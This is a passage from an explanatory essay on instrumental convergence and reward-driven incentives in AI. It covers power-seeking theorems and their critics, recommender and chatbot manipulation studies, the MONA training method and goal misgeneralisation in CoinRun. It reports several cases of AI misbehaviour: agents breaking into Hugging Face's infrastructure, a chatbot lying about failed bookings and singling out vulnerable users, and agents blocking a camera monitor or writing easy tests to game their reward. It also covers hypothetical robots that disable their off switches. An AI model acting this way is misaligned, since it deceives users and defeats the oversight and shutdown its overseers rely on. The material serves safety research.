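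They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of ways to continue. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

The result for Pac-Man assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that looks only one step ahead may have no such preference. Suppose the junction also has a reward, drawn from the same distribution as the others. A short-sighted robot compares that reward with the one for "off" and ignores the rooms beyond, so it chooses each branch in half of the draws.

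### What the theorem leaves open

The 2019 theorem concerns optimal policies in environments that have a finite number of states and that the agent can fully observe. In real environments, a lot is usually hidden from the agent, and trained policies are rarely optimal. The theorem also requires one branch to contain a copy of the other, and chance events that affect only some paths can break this match. For example, if a patch of ice on the way to each room sent the robot into the pit one time in five, but the way to "off" had no ice, the swap would no longer work exactly.

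The vote also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight. Turner and his colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to choose a good reward. But they add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The sequel drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli consider several ways of making decisions, including choosing at random and choosing after learning from the environment. Their result requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that moving the rewards can change the agent's choice. Suppose the robot at the fork accepts any end state with a reward of at least 2 and chooses among those at random. With rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 0, it always goes right in 12 of the 24 arrangements, and in the other 12 it goes each way half the time. It is never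 more likely to go left than right, even though it often settles for less than the best room. A robot wired to turn left whatever the rewards isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Turner has warned against reading too much into this work. The 2019 paper makes no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and it only conjectures that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner later concluded that optimal policies are a misleading guide to AI risk. He also thinks the first paper wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent aims to maximise, since a policy can earn a lot of reward without representing it.

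### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these theorems since *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes his fullest case and separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

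Predictions of catastrophe rest on an even stronger claim, that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad finds no good argument for this in the theorems. An agent that avoids shutdown may only be trying to remain able to save whales or drink green tea. He is right that the stronger claim needs its own argument, but people can lose control of a single machine even if that claim is false. For example, a delivery robot that blocks its own off switch is hard to stop even if it seeks no other power.

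Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how a modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In a simplified version, suppose the left branch of the toy case leads to nine end states, one for each number of sheep from one to nine. Nine of the twelve end states are now on the left, so three quarters of the draws favour the harmless branch. If the theorem predicted what agents will do, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same, the number of states on each branch is a poor guide to its choice.

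A defender can reply that the nine rewards aren't really independent. A robot with a reward for delivering parcels gets 0 however many sheep it counts, so Dreamland is no better for it than "off". This is a good reply, but it works by looking at what the robot's reward actually is. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary. (Researchers can also draw causal diagrams to look for the incentives that one particular objective creates.)

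An agent whose highest reward is for "off" will go left, and the 18 rearrangements of its rewards that would have sent it right don't change what it does. Thorstad concludes that these rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for example after slightly different training. The theorem doesn't show that the agent could easily have done so.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that agents like Sia may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. A world without people has fewer agents to interact with, so disempowering them could remove options. An agent could also prefer more options without trying to make them as secure as possible. For example, a robot might choose the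 branch with three rooms but do nothing to raise the chance that the rooms stay open from 90% to 99%.

Gallow's negative results share a weakness with the theorem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that he assumes Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Trained agents' goals aren't random, because human intentions, training data and the limits of technology constrain them. The relevant question is therefore whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have. The reviewers recommend that both sides pay more attention to those goals.

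The incentive could be weaker or stronger for the goals machines are actually given than for random ones. An engineer can give "off" the highest reward whenever an operator presses the button, which random draws would not do reliably. But companies build machines to do useful work, such as delivering parcels or writing software, and a machine can't do that work while it is off. If its reward comes only from such work, staying on will earn more reward in all of its tasks, rather than in three quarters of them.

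Bales and colleagues also describe objections to particular parts of the argument. Salib doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, because an improved successor might have different goals that the original couldn't control. Omohundro's own argument that systems would protect their goals supports this worry. Drexler questions whether advanced systems need goals of the relevant kind at all. Carlsmith replies that goals are useful for complex tasks, so designers may build them in, or they may emerge when a system trains on such tasks.

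Thorstad expects language models to avoid the crudest failures because they understand human values. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do during a long task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation whose tasks they could not solve legitimately. An outside researcher who investigated the attack said that the agents did many things for broad instrumental reasons, such as working to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it suggests that some current systems act on instrumental incentives without being told to.

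### When a means becomes an end

An agent that pursues something only as a means will stop pursuing it when it no longer serves the agent's goal. On the last of its 30 days, the chess robot would gain nothing by disabling the switch and would lose that day's ten games, so it would leave the switch alone. A robot that valued survival for its own sake might disable the switch anyway. Bostrom observes that people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but that designers could build an artificial agent that doesn't.

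Training can lead an agent to pursue a means as if it were an end. Bales and his colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields for protection. When researchers put it in an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although they were no longer useful. In a similar case that Thorstad discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

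Such a tendency can develop because training never penalises it. Suppose every training level has two keys and ten chests, each key opens one chest, and the agent receives a point for each chest it opens. An agent that wants as many keys as possible but uses them when it can will score two points, and so will an agent that wants keys only for opening chests. In a level with ten keys and two chests, the second agent stops after two keys, while the first collects eight more that it can't use.

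Nobody specified that the agents should collect shields or keys, so these tendencies pass the specification test. It is harder to tell whether the agents value the objects for their own sake, because a frozen policy might just repeat movements that used to be useful. Researchers could block the usual route to a shield and see whether the agent finds another route. They could also require the agent to give up an apple for each shield in a place where it can plainly see that there are no monsters. An agent that found a new route and gave up the apples would be pursuing shields as a goal, no longer for protection.

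In the experiments by Singh and his colleagues, selection turned a means into an end. The best reward function penalised thirst itself, although drinking helped an agent only by letting it eat.

People sometimes change their final goals on purpose. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child without particularly liking children, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. An artificial agent might similarly make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it. This could be better for people, since Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only as a means would stop as soon as it expected to do better by other methods.

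Thorstad thinks that failures like the hoarding of keys will become rarer as systems train in a wider range of environments. This is plausible for keys, because they are useless in most places and varied training would soon expose hoarding as a mistake. The argument is weaker for survival. An agent that is off earns no reward in almost any environment, so survival and success would still go together if engineers added more environments of the same kind. Steinhardt makes a similar exception for drives that are useful almost everywhere. To separate survival from success, engineers would have to include tasks in which an agent does best by letting people switch it off.

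## Incentives to influence people and data that no designer intended

An agent can also have an incentive to change the people it deals with. Such incentives usually come from a specific objective in a specific setting, so engineers can look for them without averaging over possible rewards. For example, a news site's recommender chooses which posts to show each visitor and receives a reward for every click. It can get more clicks by learning to predict what users like, or by making users easier to predict, such as by turning a mild interest in politics into anger. The reward counts clicks gained either way equally, even though no designer intended the second.

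Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study what they call auto-induced distributional shift, where a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. If a crash predictor trained in summer encounters snow in winter, its data have shifted, but the predictor did not cause the shift. A good collision alarm does cause a shift, because drivers brake in time and crashes become rarer, but this shift is welcome. A recommender that changes its users' interests also causes a shift, which is a problem because its designers wanted it to serve those interests rather than alter them.

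### Finding incentives with a causal diagram

In principle, engineers can find an incentive like this before training. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) observe that a goal and an environment together create secondary objectives, and propose using a diagram to identify them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) develop the method and prove when it works.

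A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, and a utility node for what it is trying to maximise. Chance nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes, stand for everything else. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can observe the value of the node at the arrow's start before it chooses.

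For the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. The part of the diagram that matters most is this path:

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

Another arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what they already like. The user's original opinions affect the later opinions, the clicks, and the recommender's model of the user, which it uses to choose posts.

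An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive can exist only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. The original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them, even though different original opinions might have brought it more clicks.

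Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose a user sees ten posts in a day, either all about gardening or all political attacks. A calm user clicks on 50% of gardening posts and 40% of attacks. The first attack makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 80% of attacks. The expected numbers of clicks are:

gardening: 10 × 0.5 = 5

attacks: 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6

The best policy is therefore to show attacks. If the user saw the same attacks but somehow stayed calm, they would earn only 10 × 0.4 = 4 clicks. The other 3.6 clicks come from changing the user's opinions. The formal definition makes the same comparison. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

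E[ U with X as it would be under decision d ] ≠ E[ U ]

for some alternative decision d. Here X is the user's opinions, d is showing gardening posts, and the two sides are 4 and 7.6.

The diagram contains none of these numbers. If no path runs through a variable, there is no incentive to control it, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the diagram can't show how strong it is. Engineers also have to know what causes what, which is easier for the parts of a system they built than for a user's opinions.

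Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the reward. The company trains a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In the example, the model predicts 5 clicks for gardening and 4 for attacks, so the best policy is to show gardening posts, and making the user angry no longer increases the reward. But the model has to predict the original user's clicks, so it should learn from posts offered individually. If it learned from users who had already seen a series of attacks, its predictions would include the effect of their anger. A company that regularly updated the model with recent clicks could therefore bring the incentive back.

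### How an outer training loop reveals an incentive

Engineers often use a simpler safeguard, training a system to maximize only its immediate reward. A recommender trained only on today's clicks gains no reward from angering a user to get more clicks tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it more often than by chance, even with unlimited experience, and "revealed" if it would. They found that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same.

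They demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. With a discount factor of 0, the agent is supposed to ignore the next step and defect. Despite its name, cooperation is therefore the unwanted result in this test, because the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future situation. The recommender does the same when it shows an attack that a calm user is less likely to click on.

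Agents trained in the ordinary way nearly always passed the test by defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this method, many of the agents cooperated. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more likely.

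The incentive can also be revealed without an outer loop. In another experiment, a single learner with a discount factor of 0 kept a running estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Cooperative moves made while it was mostly cooperating usually followed other cooperative moves and earned 0, while defections made while it was mostly defecting usually followed other defections and earned −1/2. The learner credited its current action with the effects of its previous one, so its estimates did not clearly favor defecting.

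A company could build an outer loop without any special algorithm. If it trained several short-sighted recommenders and kept whichever got the most clicks over a month, it would favour any that happened to shift users' tastes in ways that increased clicks.

To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates still lowers its own reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy. Cooperation then helps a competitor, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the learner that cooperated. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and very short intervals.

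Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who liked their recommendations visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, though only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers built the drift in interests into the simulation, so it is not evidence about real readers. The relevant finding is that population-based training increased it.

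### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings resembles the recommender, because its replies can change the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does to a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely.

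In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a causal diagram, the path runs from the reply, through the user's belief about the booking, to the rating.

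In other settings, the model learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme, and to encourage people who wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were undecided about a harmful act that would improve their mood for later ratings. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

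At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic because many people would prefer honest advice in a therapy-like conversation. The researchers therefore reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

The reason is that a model gets more approval by telling users apart than by treating them all the same. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs up for honest advice and the other 20 give one for encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 980 thumbs up, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that gives each user what they reward gets all 1,000. The behaviour is hard to find because a tester who samples that last model's conversations at random will see good advice 98% of the time. On standard tests for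 toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, this model scored about the same as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed existing safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour remained even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, but the model did better on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Second, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and switched to another form of deception, talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

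Nobody specified lying or targeting, so both are emergent, and an incentive easily explains both. There is also some evidence of a drive, since the harmful behaviour often carried over to other topics and sometimes to other kinds of conversation. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

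The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers also chose settings in which harmful replies would earn good ratings, so the experiment can't show how often real ratings reward harm. They argue that a small minority of users who reward harm would be enough to produce the effect, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators. The repeated training is realistic, since developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of how users can corrupt a model through their ratings. That study also notes that OpenAI disclosed problems with sycophancy in 2025.

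Later studies use newer models but mostly examine what a model does when someone gives it a goal, and how people respond. *CogManip* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 under instructions to achieve a particular outcome, such as steering a user towards an option or making the user more dependent. These instructions shifted DeepSeek-V3.2 towards emotional control. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. These studies don't test whether training on ratings would produce manipulation when no one has given the model such a goal, so the 2024 result still needs repeating on current models.

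Personalisation could make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge its replies, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. It may have a lot of information about a regular user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that such systems might gradually change what users want while appearing to serve their wishes. The warning is an argument rather than a finding, but it describes the same path through opinions as the recommender's diagram.

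### Objectives that ignore chosen paths

One response is to leave the harmful path in place but stop rewarding the agent for using it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for "delicate" states, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should promote.

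The designer first chooses a default action, such as showing an ordinary mix of posts, and estimates how the delicate state would develop under it. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected return, calculated as if the delicate state had developed in this default way:

value of an action = E[ return from the action, with the delicate state as under the default ]

This is the comparison from the recommender example, where holding the user's opinions fixed lowered the value of attacks from 7.6 clicks to 4. Farquhar and colleagues show that rewarding predicted clicks is a special case of their method.

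In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so that path is worth 0 and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to cause the accident, but it also has none to help the person out of the river.

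The researchers also tried the method in Krueger's recommender simulation. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping eventually caused more drift because it made the recommender more accurate, though it looked good at first because it slowed learning.

The path-specific objective did not stop the drift, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the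 most interesting posts happen to be radicalising, so a recommender could radicalise this user just by showing those posts.

The method is also hard to apply in practice. Someone has to draw a correct causal diagram, measure things like beliefs and decide which states count as delicate, which is partly a moral choice. When there is more than one step, experiments alone generally can't determine what would have happened under the default, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. For a chatbot, they would have to estimate what each user would have believed if the chatbot had said something else.

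### Short-sighted training with an overseer's approval

A method from Google DeepMind avoids having to list the delicate states. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, so it can't learn to set up a later gain. To keep it useful on long tasks, an overseer judges how helpful each action is likely to be in future and adds this judgement to the reward:

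reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must base the approval on a prediction, not on the action's actual results. A proof using a causal diagram shows that an agent trained this way has a control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them.

One test of the method uses a gridworld where an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. If this takes 15 steps and the intended solution takes 5, the agent earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 points by blocking the camera, compared with 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the intended solution. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns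 nothing by itself, so an agent that learns only from each step's reward and approval has no reason to do it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's data, that a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs. A network trained with MONA never blocked the camera and solved the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. However, the approval in this test was calculated from the correct solution, which real overseers rarely have.

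In a more realistic experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well even though its code was poor. With MONA it scored lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the summary. Ordinary training led it to hide clues to nationality in the wording, which a monitor did not detect. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

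MONA trains an agent to be short-sighted, so it can't fix a fault that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. MONA therefore wouldn't remedy much of what Williams and his colleagues found, because a chatbot that flatters a user or lies about a booking can get a good rating straight away. MONA is better suited to cases where the chatbot encourages a harmful act now to get better ratings later. Even then, the chatbot would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether its current reply was good.

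MONA also limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts took for a mistake until it helped win the game. An overseer would probably not have approved of that move, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn one like it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct by other means.

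Building the overseer is also difficult. Heath replaced the ideal approval with predictions from trained models. His best version never blocked the camera, but it solved the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to block the camera or to solve the task.

Approval based on results is easier to produce, but it can bring the problem back. In the loan test, the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking whether that decision was right. The clues to nationality returned because summaries that contained them led to better decisions. The prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests that developers could make the same mistake outside the training algorithm. If they trained many agents with MONA and kept those with the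 best long-term results, they would select for the strategies that MONA was meant to exclude.

MONA also removes only the incentive that this stage of training would create. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might acquire a "character" in some other way and pursue strategies that MONA does not reward. A causal diagram of the training objective would not show this tendency, because it belongs to the trained model.

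## Drives that training leaves inside a learned policy

Even when engineers know exactly what raises an agent's reward, the policy they train may pursue something else. Suppose that in training the gridworld robot always finds its parcel in the last square of the middle row. It might learn to seek parcels, that square, or the points it receives there. All three tendencies earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone can't determine which one the robot acquires.

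### How reward changes a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward misleads people about what trained agents want. In his account, reward is an event that changes the network. When it arrives, the learning algorithm estimates which earlier decisions led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations, a step called credit assignment.

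Turner gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. Those thoughts are about shops and friends rather than reward. If someone ate the pizza because they expected a rewarding sensation, the reward would strengthen that expectation instead, and they might eventually care about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks this can happen, but he sees no reason to expect it by default.

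Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to pick up litter by pressing a button whenever the robot drops something in a bin. A reward optimizer that found the button would press it and leave the litter. Turner expects a typical robot to keep picking up litter, because the presses strengthened the decisions that put litter in the bin. A robot that cared about litter would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing and weaken its concern for litter. Omohundro's book lover protects its goal for the same reason.

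Some algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the highest return, which seems to contradict the claim that training need not produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Another objection is that training keeps whatever earns high reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. But training favours anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

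Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a built-in model of the world. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and that varied training might encourage this in machines, because tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except the reward for doing them well. Language models, which he had not analysed, complicate the claim further because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have internal representations of reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

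Other writers take reward-seeking more seriously. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in reply to Turner's essay, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* names some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive in AI systems. Turner's reasoning is strong against the idea that reward must become an agent's goal, but it gives much less assurance that reward won't become a language model's goal.

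### Learned optimisers

Turner's account leaves open whether a policy reacts to what it observes or plans ahead. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) concentrate on networks that plan. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the designer, not the cap, searched for a good shape. Most networks that label images aren't optimisers either.

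The training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for network settings that perform well. If it finds a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and his colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser. Engineers choose the base objective, which scores the network during training. They do not choose the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its own search. If each search finds the best available option, then

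θ* = arg max E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = arg max E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the network's settings and π for a policy. The first line gives the settings that training selects, and the second gives the policy that a network with settings θ follows. The base objective scores only the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training.

For example, an agent might learn to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red object. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, and they call the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that matches what the designers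 want. Their examples of cleaning robots show several ways in which pseudo-alignment could arise:

| The robot's own objective | Why it cleans well in training | What it might do later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep a dusty floor as often as possible | Each sweep leaves the floor clean. | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. |
| Have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest place to find dust. | It vacuums up the soil from a potted plant. |
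| Minimise the amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. | It stops cleaning when it learns that the dirt still exists. |

The last robot becomes less useful as its knowledge improves, so good behaviour from a less capable system is weak evidence that a more capable one will behave well.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button as often as possible behaves the same way as one that wants light, so both earn the same reward in training. A substitute objective can also save computation. A robot that values a full battery for its own sake doesn't have to work out how electricity will help it deliver parcels every time it passes the charger.

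Hubinger and his colleagues expect learned optimisers to be more likely in large networks and in networks with memory. They expect the same where training favours compact solutions, because a search procedure can replace a long list of rules. A penalty on computing time should make learned optimisers less likely. These are hypotheses, and the researchers say the conditions that produce learned optimisers are very poorly understood.

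Both accounts predict that an agent can earn high reward in training and pursue something else afterwards. They differ over what it will do in an unfamiliar place. Turner's account predicts habits triggered by the kinds of situation that preceded reward in training, such as turning towards a red door when one comes into view. A learned optimiser, like the robot that simulates its routes, could find new ways to reach red objects. An agent with strong habits might also learn to plan, so the two accounts are compatible.

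### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

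Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective. An agent that gets stuck or runs into a monster has a capability failure instead. To separate the two, researchers compare how well a path fits an agent with some goal and how well it fits a device that follows a fixed rule. In a small gridworld, this comparison gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old location, and only 0.07 when it had memorised one route and got lost after starting elsewhere. The calculation is impractical in most larger environments.

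In CoinRun, the agent learned a tendency to move right that matched neither the reward nor its own predictions of reward. One part of its network chose actions, and another, the critic, predicted the return. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall at the end, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent might therefore have been seeking the wall rather than simply moving right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

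Agents in other games learned different substitutes. One that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. The agent that hoarded keys and neglected chests sometimes spent the rest of a round trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Its drive seems to have attached to the sight of a key, regardless of the key's use.

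In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. This approach worked less well in the maze. Langosco and his colleagues first trained a mouse with its cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go there. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

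However, an engineer has to know what to vary. Someone who never noticed that the coin stayed in one place would have no reason to move it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an alternative in which an agent keeps learning on the new levels without receiving reward information there. This reduces the need to foresee every change, but someone still has to give the agent access to the new levels.

The tendency to move right passes the specification test for emergence because the reward refers only to the coin, so a policy can acquire a drive that its reward doesn't specify. The result isn't evidence of a learned optimiser, as Langosco and his colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can run right and jump over obstacles without searching through plans. It also may not apply to language models, which start with a lot of knowledge about what people are likely to want, because these agents were small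 networks that learned arcade-style games from scratch.

### Two rewards that combined badly

Whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly despite a correct reward, an agent in a later experiment scored well by doing something its designers didn't want. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model, Llama 2, to provide an intrinsic reward for agents playing NetHack, a difficult game in which a player explores a dungeon full of monsters. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", asked which it preferred, and trained a separate reward model to give higher scores to the preferred messages.

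As in Schmidhuber's design, the agent's total reward was the sum of an intrinsic reward and a task reward, here with an adjustable weight on each. When trained on the intrinsic reward alone, the agent played fairly sensibly. It learned to survive longer and kill more monsters, and it got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. It was also less likely to kill its pet than an agent without Motif's reward.

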